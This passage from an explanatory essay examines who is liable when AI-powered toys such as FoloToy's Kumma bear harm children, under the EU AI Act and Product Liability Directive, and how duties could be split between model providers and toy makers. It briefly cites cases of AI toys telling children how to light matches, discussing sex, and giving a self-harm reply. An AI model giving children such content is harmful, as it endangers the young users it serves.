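Under the Act, FoloToy would be the provider of the finished AI system because it sells the bear under its own name. A business also becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on an existing one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then has to cooperate and hand over information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

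An AI toy is high-risk only if EU toy law requires an outside body to assess it and the AI is a safety component or is itself the product. Many toy makers can certify their own products by following recognised standards, so a bear like Kumma might not be high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems in products also do not apply yet.

To get compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, an injured person must show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but does not need to prove negligence. The directive treats software as a product, whether the company sells it on a disc or runs it in the cloud. It is due to apply, through each member state's national law, to products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026.

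If a child in Lyon burns her hand after a new talking bear explains how to light a match, her family could sue the toy company. If that company is outside the EU, they could also sue the importer. They could sue the model provider too if the model was a defective component that made the bear defective. If several companies are liable, the family can recover the full amount from any of them.

The model provider would have a decent defence. Adults have good reasons to ask how to light a match, so a general-purpose model that answers is not obviously defective. The directive also protects a component maker if the defect comes from the design of the finished product. The provider's defence would be weaker if it had sold the model as suitable for toys, or if the provider's own "child mode" had failed.

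Under the directive, a manufacturer remains liable for defects caused by software updates under its control, even if the bear was safe when it left the factory. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and may presume that the product was defective if a company refuses. No contract can limit what the injured child can recover, though the toy company and model provider can still argue afterwards about who bears the cost. If the provider pays €500,000, its indemnity may entitle it to recover that money from the toy company, but the toy company may not have it.

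But the directive covers only certain kinds of harm, including physical injury and medically recognised psychological damage. If a bear talks to a child about sex and the child is confused but not ill, the family probably has no claim under it. Advertising law is more useful in that case, because it requires the company to have grounds for calling the toy suitable for children.

### Who should carry more of the burden

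The best argument for putting the burden on the wrapper company is that it chooses the market. OpenAI supplies one model to companies that make tax software, novels and toys, and cannot test every product they might build. FoloToy decided to put the model in a bear, wrote the instructions, offered customers a choice of models and made the claim. If providers had to answer for every product, they might refuse small developers or ban children's products. Some advocates would welcome a ban, but it would end useful products such as children's language tutors.

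The first argument for putting more of the burden on model providers is that it would reduce duplicate testing. If 50 toy companies each test the same model's basic behaviour with children, they repeat much of the same work. The provider could do that work once and share the results. It can also see failures across many products and cut off a developer within a day, as OpenAI did. R.J. Cross of PIRG objects that providers that have not released a chatbot for young children themselves let "anyone with a credit card" build one. OpenAI answers that it enforces its rules protecting minors, which apply to every developer, but PIRG's sign-up test suggests that OpenAI often doesn't know which developers are making toys.

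Sometimes nobody can identify the wrapper company responsible for a product. *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a plush toy for three-year-olds that answered a question about sex with a reply meant for someone at risk of self-harm. The BBC tested the toy in November 2026, and nobody could establish who made it. A legal duty to hold evidence does little if regulators cannot find the company it applies to. The shop can refuse to sell such a toy, as Amazon's approval rule now allows, and a model provider could refuse to serve a developer that won't identify its product.

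Pendley proposes a reasonable division of the work. The manufacturer would arrange and pay for the testing, and the model provider would have to cooperate. For a toy, the provider should at least ask whether the product is for children, supply test results that cover children's questions, offer a fixed version of the model and give notice before it changes. The manufacturer would still have to test the finished bear.
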